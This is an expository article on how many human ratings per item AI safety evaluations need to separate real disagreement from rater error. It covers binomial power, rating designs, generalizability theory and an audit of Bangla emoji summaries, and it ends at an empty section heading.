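# How many human judgments per item safety evaluations need to detect real disagreement

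## Items, raters and two kinds of disagreement

Companies that build AI chatbots test their safety partly by paying people to judge whether the chatbots' responses are harmful. People often disagree about harm, and every judgment costs money, so test designers must decide how many people should judge each response. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, put the usual number at one to five. Whether that is enough depends on what the tester wants to learn and why people disagree.

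Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have had a cough for three weeks, and it replies with a recipe for ginger tea and a get-well wish. Five people read the exchange and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the last reply is unsafe for any reason. (*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints this question from DICES, a set of chatbot conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gathered dozens of safety judgments on each conversation in *DICES Dataset*.) Three of the five answer yes because a three-week cough can be a sign of something serious and the reply never mentions a doctor. Two answer no because tea does no harm and the user did not ask for a diagnosis.

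Many test sets would store only the majority label, "unsafe". The tea recipe would then look the same in the data as a reply with bomb-making instructions that all five people judged unsafe. If one of the three people who judged the tea reply unsafe had judged it safe, the label would be "safe", and later users of the data couldn't tell how close the vote was. An automatic filter that gives the tea reply a 60% chance of being unsafe matches the split among the five people, but it gets the same credit as a filter that gives it 99%. The label also hides which people gave which judgment. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a real DICES conversation where the model suggested tea for a cough. College-educated people judged the reply unsafe, and people with a high-school education or less judged it safe.

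An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a prompt with a model's response, or a whole conversation. A *rater* is a person who judges items, and a *rating* is one rater's judgment of one item. N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item, so a test with 200 replies and five ratings of each has N = 200, K = 5 and N × K = 1,000 ratings. The *majority label* is the answer that most raters of an item gave, kept in place of their individual ratings. A *single-label benchmark* is a test set that keeps one label per item, whether it came from one rater or from combining several ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, argue for keeping the whole N × K table of ratings rather than reducing it to N labels.

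### Real disagreement and rater error

The three-to-two split over the tea could mean that people hold different views about medical advice from chatbots, or that somebody clicked the wrong button. *Real disagreement* means differences between raters that would persist if the same people judged the same item again. *Rater error* is variation that would not persist, caused by slips, inattention or misread instructions.

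DICES has examples of both. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's answers and compared them with rules fitted to the labels of safety experts. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied well. This is error, because the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting an offensive remark. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions did not say whether changing the subject is good enough, and a thoughtful person can think it isn't. This is real disagreement, although a clearer instruction might remove some of it.

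Misread instructions fit the definition a little awkwardly. A rater who thinks the job is to judge the user will probably think so next week too, so simply repeating the test would not expose the mistake. It still counts as error because explaining the task would remove it. The definition also counts it as error when a rater who is torn about the tea says "yes" on Monday and "no" on Friday, though that rater has done nothing wrong. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, draws the line elsewhere. Her term "human label variation" covers outright disagreement, subjectivity and items with several plausible answers.

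Asking people to rate the same items twice helps show how much of the disagreement in ordinary rating data is error. Few researchers have done this, and those who did found a good deal of error. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 paid online workers judge 50 texts for each of four language tasks, then judge them again two weeks later. About a quarter of the answers changed. On the task closest to safety, spotting offensive language, raters agreed with their own earlier answers 74% of the time and with one another 68% of the time. Raters would agree with themselves 100% of the time if all disagreement came from settled opinion, and no more often than with one another if it all came from error. The result is much closer to the second case. But the texts were ones on which earlier raters had already disagreed, and 16 people is a small group, so the proportion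 of error should not be generalized to all safety data.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder result from a different method. Four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 sentence pairs, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. They upheld 89% of their own reasons. This test is easier to pass than answering afresh, because rereading their reasons could persuade raters again. Even so, 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that its own rater no longer supported.

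Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using patterns of agreement to infer why raters disagree on an item. Under their scheme, raters who are consistent over time but differ from one another hold different perspectives, while raters who are also inconsistent over time face an ambiguous item or are doing poor work. They then had researchers sort the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The hand sorting did not match the agreement figures, and on some tasks the researchers barely agreed with one another. The scheme is reasonable, but it is not reliable enough to determine the cause of disagreement on a single item.

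### Four aims

Testers collect safety ratings for at least four purposes, and a number of ratings that is ample for one can be useless for another.

A developer may only want to rank two models, such as this month's version and last month's, by how often they give unsafe replies. Some errors then cancel, because a rater who is strict about everything marks down both versions. A regulator or a customer may instead want an average harm rate, the share of a model's replies that people would call unsafe. Strictness then affects the result, because a panel of strict raters produces a higher rate. The choice of prompts matters too, because a handful cannot represent everything users ask.

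Someone who writes the rules for a chatbot may want to know how opinion splits on the tea reply itself. Only ratings of that reply can show this, however many other replies are rated. Lastly, a researcher may want to detect a difference between groups of raters, such as younger and older people. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES partly for this purpose. Detecting such a difference depends on the number of people in each group, because a thousand ratings from ten people still give the views of only ten people.

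With 1,000 ratings, an evaluation can collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies or 50 ratings on each of 20. The first option covers a wide range of the model's behaviour but gives almost no information about how raters would split on any single reply. The second shows fairly well how opinion divides on the 20 replies, but they are a small sample of what the model does. Korn and Welty likewise conclude that no ratio of raters to items is best for every purpose.

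### Significance and power

Any of these aims can fail by chance, depending on who rated which items. Researchers guard against this with significance tests. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how these tests work. Suppose 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. An experimenter who doesn't know this asks a sample of 100 people which they prefer.

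The test starts from the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the two chatbots are equally good and each person is equally likely to pick either one. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If 61 of the 100 people choose B, the p-value is about 0.035. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so when there is no difference, they wrongly report one at most 5% of the time. If 60 people choose B, the p-value is about 0.057, and the test finds no significant difference.

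*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In the example, it is the chance that at least 61 of the 100 people choose B if 65% of the population would. That chance is a little over 80%, the level researchers usually regard as adequate. With only 25 people, a significant result requires at least 18 votes for B, and the power drops to about 30%, so the experimenter would miss the preference about 70% of the time.

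Underpowered studies miss most real differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 25 votes, B needs at least 18, or 72%, to reach significance, so any significant result in B's favour must overstate the true figure of 65%.

Each person in this example gives one answer, so the experimenter has only one number to choose. In a safety test, the evaluator chooses both the number of items, N, and the number of ratings per item, K. One hundred ratings could be 100 items with one rating each or 20 items with five, and the two plans generally differ in statistical power. Homan and colleagues complain that nearly all statistical tools for AI evaluation account for variation between items but ignore variation between responses to the same item. An evaluator who ignores variation between responses cannot calculate how much extra raters would help.

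### Who rates what

N and K also don't specify which raters judge which items. In a *crossed design*, every rater judges every item, as in the smaller part of DICES, where 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. In a *batched design*, the items are split into batches, and each batch has its own set of raters, who judge every item in it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Stanford collection of social media comments, which raters judged in batches of 20. In a *sparse design*, each rater judges only some of the items, and the items that raters share may or may not link all of them.

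The grid shows which of four items each of four raters would judge.

| Rater | Crossed | Batched | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |

The batched and sparse columns each have K = 2 and eight ratings. If A and B happen to be strict, the batched design makes items 1 and 2 look worse than items 3 and 4, and an analyst can't tell from the ratings whether the items or the raters are responsible. In the sparse column, B also judges item 3 alongside C, so the analyst can compare their ratings of the same item. With either design, the analyst needs to know which ratings came from the same person, and many public datasets omit this.

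### Where three to five came from

Aroyo and colleagues note that most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation. Researchers who give a source for this practice tend to cite *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), an early study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a little money. Snow and colleagues wanted to know whether these workers could replace the experts who had until then labelled text for language research, often to train software.

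They collected ten labels per item on five tasks. The number people remember, four labels per item, comes from one task, in which workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of two workers, then three, and so on, and checked when the average agreed with a panel of experts as well as a single expert did. This took four workers when all the scales were pooled, but the number varied widely between scales. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, surprise needed nine, and ten were not enough for fear. A simple program trained on one set of non-expert labels also did better than one trained on a single expert's labels on five of the seven scales.

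So four is the number of amateurs needed to match one expert, when expert opinion is the standard. It doesn't measure how opinion splits over a cough remedy, and it was never calculated to give enough power to tell two models apart. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the custom comes from the literature on machine learning, not the literature on evaluating it.

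Evaluators adopted the number anyway. Card and colleagues looked at papers from a major 2019 language-technology conference that had people score the output of competing models, and found that 57% of the experiments used three ratings per item. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long machine-written texts, and found that power calculations were still exceedingly rare.

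Card and colleagues showed why this omission matters by simulating the most common design in their survey, three raters on each of 100 items, with as much variation between raters and items as they saw in most of the large datasets they examined. The design had adequate power only when the two models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were ratings of writing quality, so the threshold for safety ratings may well differ, but 0.2 is a large gap between two versions of the same product.

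## What a few ratings can show about one item

Three of the five people who read the ginger tea exchange called the reply unsafe. If those five were a random sample of the public, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of public opinion under which such a vote would not be surprising) runs from 15% to 95% unsafe. So the reply could be one that most people think harmless or one that nearly everyone thinks dangerous. If 15 of 25 people had said "unsafe", the interval would be 39% to 79%, and with 60 of 100 it would be 50% to 70%. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) mentions a collection of toxicity labels from 641 people, enough to reduce the margin to about four points either side, but it covers only 15 texts.

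These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible vote split when K people answer independently and each has the same chance of saying "unsafe". It describes a real panel only if the raters are drawn at random from the population of interest and don't influence one another.

### Unseen minorities and wrong majorities

Suppose 20% of the population finds a reply unsafe. Three randomly chosen raters all say "safe" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and all say "unsafe" with probability 0.8%, so they are unanimous 52% of the time. Five raters are unanimous 33% of the time, so in a test set with five ratings per item, about a third of such replies would show no disagreement.

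The chance that at least one of K raters belongs to a 20% minority is 1 − 0.8^K, which reaches 95% at K = 14. Reaching 95% takes 29 raters for a 10% minority and 59 for a 5% minority. Even then, the evaluator has only learned that somebody objects, because one objection among 14 ratings is weak evidence of how large the minority is.

Statistical analysis recovers only part of what small panels miss. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical model for separating real disagreement from spam (junk answers) and tests it on artificial data with 3 to 15 raters per item and a minority of 10% to 50% of the raters. The model needed more ratings to estimate the opinions of smaller minorities. One cause is that small panels often include nobody from the minority. If raters are drawn at random, the binomial distribution implies that a 10% minority has no rater on 73% of items with three raters each, and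 on 21% of items with 15.

Even an evaluator who only wants the majority label can be misled by a small panel, because the panel's majority may differ from the population's. The usual panel does well when opinion is lopsided, but not much better than chance when it is closely divided. If the population splits 60/40, the majority label from three raters matches the larger side 65% of the time. Five raters raise this to 68% and 25 raise it to 85%, while reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. With an 80/20 split, three raters match the larger side 90% of the time and five match it 94% of the time.

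Some published advice on numbers of raters sounds more encouraging because it addresses how items compare with one another. DeBruine and Jones (2018), in *How many raters do I need?*, drew random samples from 2,513 people who had rated photographs of faces for attractiveness. Average scores from 15 raters typically had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the full group. That result depends on the faces differing a good deal, and the correlation across a whole set can be high even when the score of any one face is some way off. Fifteen raters may be plenty for sorting replies from worst to best and still leave the split on the tea reply very uncertain.

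### Telling dissent from error

So far we have assumed that every rating is an honest opinion, but raters can also make careless mistakes. If the whole population agrees about a reply but each rater carelessly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance of at least one dissent among five raters is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A single dissent among five ratings is therefore weak evidence of real disagreement.

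In a significance test, the null hypothesis is that all dissent on the reply is error, at a known rate of 10%. The evaluator sets a threshold at the smallest number of dissents that error alone would reach or exceed less than 5% of the time, and infers real disagreement only if the panel reaches it. With five raters, error alone produces two or more dissents 8% of the time, so the threshold is three. With 25 raters, the threshold is six.

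Suppose next that the reply is contested, and 30% of ratings from the population would be dissents. Five raters reach the threshold of three dissents only 16% of the time. Twenty-five raters reach their threshold of six 81% of the time, which is adequate power.

| Raters (K) | Unanimous, if 20% of people dissent | Majority label right, if people split 60/40 | Dissents needed to rule out 10% error | Power, if 30% of ratings dissent |
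|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 65% | 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 68% | 3 | 16% |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | 4 | 27% |
| 15 | 4% | 79% | 5 | 48% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 85% | 6 | 81% |

Power drops from three raters to five because the five-rater rule is stricter. Dissents come in whole numbers, so the test can rarely use its full 5% allowance for false alarms. The three-rater rule gives a false alarm 2.8% of the time, and the five-rater rule only 0.9%. An evaluator who accepted an 8% false alarm rate could set the five-rater threshold at two dissents and get 47% power.

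The test assumes that raters make errors independently, which may not hold in real panels. A confusing sentence in the reply can mislead several raters at once, and a group that misreads the instructions in the same way would look just like a minority with a different view. The test also cannot show whether a dissenter objects to this reply in particular (an item-by-rater interaction) or is strict about everything. Telling these apart requires the same people to rate many items.

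The other assumption is that the evaluator knows the error rate, and one round of ratings cannot supply it.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Repeat ratings can. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item again and again, with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the chance that any one answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

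f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The error rate, f, is thus a little more than half of r, the rate at which people contradict themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters agreed with themselves on offensive language 74% of the time, so r is about 26% and f is about 15%.

Gordon and colleagues used a much larger source, a set of 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had people mark as toxic or not. They estimated an average error rate of 12% from its 100,696 repeat ratings. To check the method, they took 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same comment three or more times and used that person's most common answer as the primary label. This gave an error rate of 10.1%, compared with the method's estimate of 11.2%. The 10% error rate in the worked test is therefore realistic for judgments of this sort, though slightly low.

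The same model can be used to correct an observed split for slips. If a share m of the population has "unsafe" as its primary label, the share of "unsafe" ratings will be m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f, because slips go in both directions. Slips therefore pull every split towards 50/50. With f at 10%, a reply that draws 30% dissent has a real minority of 25%. A real minority of 30% would produce 34% dissent, and the test's power would be 22% with five raters and 90% with 25.

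Other studies report similar error rates, though few concern safety. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six cases in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. These were probably the more diligent participants, since 1,227 had passed the attention checks and most of them dropped out early. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and did so again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points either way. People who had called one response only "slightly better" were especially likely to change their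 preference, so asking raters how strongly they hold a judgment may be an easy way to find the ratings most likely to be unstable.

Published error rates are scarce and hard to compare. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of those repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their earlier answers. The two that varied the interval both found that consistency fell as it lengthened. Repeating items on the same afternoon will therefore probably understate the error rate, while repeating them months later will count real changes of mind as error. Keswani and colleagues saw signs of both real change and error. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over the sessions, weighing fewer facts about each patient, while others wavered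 with no visible pattern.

Another approach is to examine the reason behind a rating instead of asking the rater to repeat it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a set of social media posts whose raters chose a label and highlighted the words that led them to it. Among pairs of raters who disagreed about a post on the border between hateful and merely offensive, 73% had highlighted substantially the same words. This is evidence that dissenters were reading the posts. It is weaker evidence against error in general, because a rater who wavers between "hateful" and "offensive" would highlight the same slur whichever label they chose.

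### Error rates that differ between items

An average error rate is a poor guide to a particular item. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the kidney study, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, which recruited 82 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 12% to 14% of the time on three cases that divided the group. Jigsaw's comments follow the same pattern. When between 55% and 60% of raters had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies an error rate of 17.6%.

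This is a problem for the test because evaluators most want to use it on items that people find hard to judge. Suppose an evaluator assumes 10% error, uses 25 raters and looks for six dissents, but the true error rate on the item is 17.6%. Error alone then produces six or more dissents 27% of the time, instead of the 3% the evaluator expects. Allowing for the higher error rate raises the threshold to nine dissents, which cuts the power to detect 30% dissent from 81% to 32%. Twenty-five raters are therefore enough only if errors on the item are fairly rare.

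Errors may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores within three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language.

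The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If unreliable raters tend to say "harmless", a dissenting "safe" rating on a dangerous reply is more likely to be a mistake than a dissenting "unsafe" rating on a harmless one, and a test that assumes the same error rate for both will give misleading results. But part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 will look very consistent whether or not they are thinking. The labels that changed after the inconsistent raters were removed are therefore not necessarily better.

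### Two ratings on each of many items

Most test sets have too few ratings of each reply to support a firm conclusion about it, but they have many replies, and the small amounts of evidence from each can be combined.

One rating per item provides no evidence about disagreement. For example, in one set of 500 replies, everyone might agree that 100 are unsafe and 400 are safe. In another set of 500, every reply might split the population, with 20% calling it unsafe and 80% calling it safe. One error-free rating of each reply would yield about 100 "unsafe" labels in both sets, and no analysis of those labels alone could tell the sets apart. Nor could it detect rating errors, because each item has no second rating for comparison. Gordon and colleagues trace the argument for asking people the same question twice to 1946 work on survey methods.

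A second rating of each reply, by a different person, is enough to tell the two sets apart. The two ratings always match in the first set, but they differ for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of replies in the second, or about 160 replies.

Counting splits between raters can still reveal real disagreement when raters make errors. Suppose that 400 of the 500 replies have only the usual 10% error, and the other 100 are contested, with 30% of raters dissenting. Pairs of raters would split on 18% of the ordinary replies and 42% of the contested ones, or about 72 + 42 = 114 replies. If all 500 were ordinary, the evaluator would expect 90 splits and would see 105 or more less than 5% of the time. With 105 as the threshold, the evaluator has about an 85% chance of detecting that the set contains real disagreement, using only two ratings per reply. As before, this depends on knowing the error rate. If it were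 12%, error alone would produce about 106 splits.

The evaluator still won't know which replies are contested. Of the 114 replies whose two raters disagreed, 72 are ordinary replies where one rater made a mistake. Another 58 of the 100 contested replies got two matching ratings, so they look uncontested. Sending every split reply to a policy team for discussion would mostly waste the team's time.

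Two ratings per reply also cannot always distinguish mild disagreement over many replies from deep disagreement over fewer. In one hypothetical set, people could split 20/80 between "unsafe" and "safe" on half of the replies, all say "unsafe" on 10% and all say "safe" on 40%. In another, they could split evenly on 32% of replies, all say "unsafe" on 4% and all say "safe" on 64%. If raters make no errors, both sets produce two "unsafe" ratings on 12% of replies, a split on 16% and two "safe" ratings on 72%. A third rating helps distinguish the two sets, because all three raters say "unsafe" on 10.4% of replies in the first and 8% in the second.

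An evaluator who has to identify the contested replies could instead use the same 1,000 ratings to get 25 on each of 40 randomly chosen replies. About eight of the 40 would be contested. The single-item test would correctly flag six or seven of those and wrongly flag about one ordinary reply. The other 460 replies would have no ratings.

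## Separating sources of variation with generalizability theory

Suppose raters score each reply for harm from 0 to 5. An evaluator would usually average the K scores for each reply and compare the averages. Examiners have long done the same with essays, and they judge such averages by their *reliability*, the expected correlation between one panel's averages and those of a second panel of the same size rating the same items. A reliability of 1 means the second panel would reproduce the differences between items, and 0 means the first panel's differences were all noise. By convention, testers often ask for at least 0.8.

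### The reliability of an average

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how reliability grows as a test gets longer, and it works equally well for adding raters. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, set out the classical reasoning, in which each score is the sum of a true score and an error. An item's *true score* is the average rating it would get from infinitely many raters, not a correct answer.

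Let T be the variance of the true scores across items (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and let E be the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent, averaging K ratings leaves T unchanged and divides E by K. A single rating therefore has reliability ρ = T / (T + E), and the average of K ratings has reliability R = T / (T + E/K). Writing R in terms of ρ gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

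R = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

An evaluator can estimate ρ from the correlation between two raters' scores across the items. If ρ is 0.6, three raters give a reliability of 0.82. If ρ is 0.3, three raters give 0.56, five give 0.68, and it takes ten to pass 0.8.

The formula's weakness is that E combines every reason two ratings of an item might differ. One rater may be strict about everything, two raters may hold different views about a particular reply, or someone may have clicked the wrong button. These call for different remedies, and some are harmless for certain purposes.

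### Variance components

Generalizability theory divides the error into its sources. Psychologists had applied the analysis of variance to test scores since the 1930s, as Lee and Harris recount, but Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the first full account of the theory in a 1972 book. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now a standard reference.

In a crossed design, the theory treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

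rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual.

The item effect is how far the item's true score lies from the overall mean. The rater effect is the rater's general strictness or leniency. The residual is whatever remains. Each effect has a variance component:

- σ²(i) is the variance between items' true scores.
- σ²(r) is the variance between raters in strictness.
- σ²(ir,e) is the variance of the residual. It combines the *item-by-rater interaction*, meaning a rater's particular view of a particular item, with rater error, which the letter e stands for.

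In generalizability theory, "error" has a broader meaning than in other discussions of disagreement: it covers anything that moves a panel's average away from the average of all possible raters. A thoughtful dissenter adds to this error, as does a careless one, so low reliability doesn't show that the raters did poor work.

Which variance components count as error depends on how the scores will be used. If they are only used to rank items, rater strictness can be ignored, because in a crossed design a strict rater lowers every item's score equally. The *relative error* variance is therefore σ²(ir,e)/K. If the level of the scores matters, for instance because replies above 3 will be blocked, strictness also counts as error, and the *absolute error* variance is (σ²(r) + σ²(ir,e))/K.

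The reliability of a ranking is then

R = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(ir,e)/K),

which the theory calls the *generalizability coefficient*. In this simple design it gives the same answer as Spearman–Brown. Putting absolute error in place of relative error gives the *dependability coefficient*, which is never higher. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, adds that the two coincide when every item has its own separate raters. Strictness then affects the ranking too, unless the analyst removes it with a statistical adjustment such as a Rasch model.

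Applying the theory takes two steps. In a *generalizability study*, or G study, the evaluator collects a table of ratings and estimates the variance components. In a *decision study*, or D study, the evaluator uses those estimates to predict how reliable designs with other numbers of raters and items would be. The D study needs no new ratings, so a small pilot can guide the design of a much larger test.

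### Three raters can be enough

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example that suits a small panel. The items are 120 written requests in which English learners ask a professor for more time. Three human raters score each request's appropriateness from 0 to 5. Kishore simulated all the ratings, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real raters.

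The variance components are 0.871 for requests, 0.145 for rater strictness and 0.391 for the residual. One rater's ranking of the requests has a reliability of 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. Averaging two raters would raise this to 0.82. With three, the residual falls to 0.391/3 = 0.130 and the reliability rises to 0.87. The dependability coefficient, which applies to the level of the scores rather than their ranking, is 0.62 with one rater and 0.83 with three.

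Three raters do so well here largely because the requests differ a great deal. If the variance between requests were 0.2 instead of 0.871 and the raters behaved the same way, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take eight raters. A safety test that mixes requests for bomb-making instructions with requests about ginger tea will therefore tend to show high reliability, even though the same raters would look much less reliable on a set of only borderline replies.

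The panel would also be too small for estimating the average score of all such requests, which is the analogue of an average harm rate. In a crossed design with N items and K raters, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(i)/N + σ²(r)/K + σ²(ir,e)/(NK).

The standard error is the square root of this, which is 0.24 points with 120 requests and three raters. Ten times as many requests would reduce it only to 0.22, because the same three people's strictness affects every score. Ten times as many raters would reduce it to 0.11. So the three raters can sort the requests reliably but can't say very precisely how good the requests are overall.

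High reliability also does not rule out a mistake that all raters share. If everyone misreads the instructions and marks down long replies, the differences between long and short replies become part of σ²(i), and reliability goes up.

### Opinion and error in the residual

The residual of 0.391 doesn't show whether the raters in the example disagreed or made mistakes. Suppose one rater gave a request 5 points when the request's average score and the rater's usual strictness would predict 4. The extra point could be a settled opinion about this request or a slip. Each rater scored each request only once, so no calculation can divide the point between the two. The reliability of the three-rater average would be 0.87 whether the residual was all opinion or all error.

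Repeated ratings make the division possible. If each rater judges each item m times, without remembering the earlier answers, the variation among one person's ratings of the same item gives an estimate of rater error, σ²(e). Whatever is left of the residual is the interaction, σ²(ir). The relative error becomes

σ²(ir)/K + σ²(e)/(Km).

If Kishore's residual were all error, having the three raters score everything twice would raise the reliability from 0.87 to 0.93, but if it were all opinion, the second round would add nothing. Six different raters scoring everything once would produce the same number of ratings and reach 0.93 in either case. Repeat ratings are therefore a poor way to improve an average, but they help explain why raters differ, and repeating a sample of the items is usually enough for that.

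The same division applies to yes-or-no judgments. Suppose 60% of ratings of the ginger tea reply are "unsafe", and each rater slips 10% of the time. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the variance of the ratings is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Slips account for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of this, and lasting differences between people account for the other 0.15. From one round of ratings, we can estimate only the total. The 0.15 also combines differences in raters' general strictness with differences in their views of this particular reply.

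Brennan points out in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) that the occasion of a rating can be a separate source of variation, so the interval between the two rounds of rating affects how much of the residual looks like settled opinion.

### From items to systems

Safety testers often want to compare whole systems rather than single replies. Suppose every system answers the same N prompts and the same K raters judge every answer, so that each system receives N × K ratings. The reliability of the systems' ranking is

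R = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sp)/N + σ²(sr)/K + σ²(spr,e)/(NK)].

Here σ²(s) is the variance between systems' true average scores. The system-by-prompt component, σ²(sp), measures how much systems' relative performance changes from prompt to prompt. The system-by-rater component, σ²(sr), measures how much raters differ in which systems they favour. For example, if one chatbot answers medical questions more freely than another, raters who worry about medical advice would repeatedly mark it down. The last component, σ²(spr,e), contains both rater error and raters' opinions about individual answers.

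Estimating σ²(sr) doesn't require repeat ratings, because each rater judges each system on many prompts. A rater's lasting preference for one system shows up across those prompts, while occasional slips tend to average out.

More prompts reduce two of the three error terms, and more raters reduce the third and one of those two. Whether to spend the budget on prompts or raters depends on the sizes of the variance components. Raters hardly matter in one of Brennan's examples, a Californian science assessment in which students correspond to systems and practical tasks to prompts. Three raters scored five tasks per student. The variance between students was 0.298, the student-by-task component was 0.493, and the student-by-rater component was zero to three decimal places. This design had a reliability of 0.73, but a single rater scoring ten tasks would have achieved 0.82 with a third fewer ratings.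 Brennan attributes the small differences between raters to clear scoring rules and good training, and warns that raters will not always agree so closely. Studies of school grading in 1912 and 1913 found that teachers gave widely different marks to the same work.

The formula also yields the best split of a fixed budget. If each system can have B = N × K ratings, the error is smallest when

K = √(B × σ²(sr) / σ²(sp)).

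The calculated best number of raters for the science assessment is zero, so the evaluator should use the minimum of one and put the remaining effort into tasks. The best number rises as raters disagree more about which systems are good.

### An audit in which three raters were too few

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) reanalysed one of their own tests, in which raters differed a great deal. Eight language models each summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings in a fully crossed design. The test was not about safety, but safety testers often compare models in a similar way, with a few raters and a few hundred prompts.

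The models' average scores ranged from 3.33 to 3.67. The usual way to test such differences is to average the three ratings of each summary and compare two models across the 290 sentences. Nineteen of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on this test, or 13 after correcting for multiple comparisons. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant.

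The analysis of variance behind this result uses *mean squares*, which put different sources of variation on a common scale. The mean square for systems is 11.85, which is the variance of the eight models' averages multiplied by 870, the number of ratings per model. The residual mean square is 0.64, roughly what the mean square for systems would be if the models were equally good and their averages differed only because of noise in single ratings. The usual tests in effect compare these two mean squares. Their ratio, called F, is 18.6, and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁶.

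The system-by-rater mean square was 20.25, which is roughly what the systems' mean square would be if the models were equally good but raters had different favourites. Dividing the systems' mean square by it gives 11.85 / 20.25 = 0.59, with a p-value of 0.76. The eight models' averages were therefore closer together than we would expect from the raters' differing tastes alone. All three raters agreed on which model was better in only five of the 28 pairs, compared with about seven if each had chosen by tossing a coin.

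The raters differed greatly in strictness, with average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but these differences cancel when the same people rate every model. Their differing preferences did distort the comparison. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, another gave less than a tenth, and the third showed no clear preference for length. Some models averaged nearly five emojis and others fewer than three, so the choice of raters largely determined which models did well. Removing one rater moved Claude-3-Haiku from third to first, and removing a different one moved it to last.

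A study this small could easily miss a real difference, so these results don't show that the models are equally good. With three raters and eight models, F has to reach about 2.8 for significance, which would have required the models' averages to be more than twice as far apart as they were.

### Why more sentences would not help

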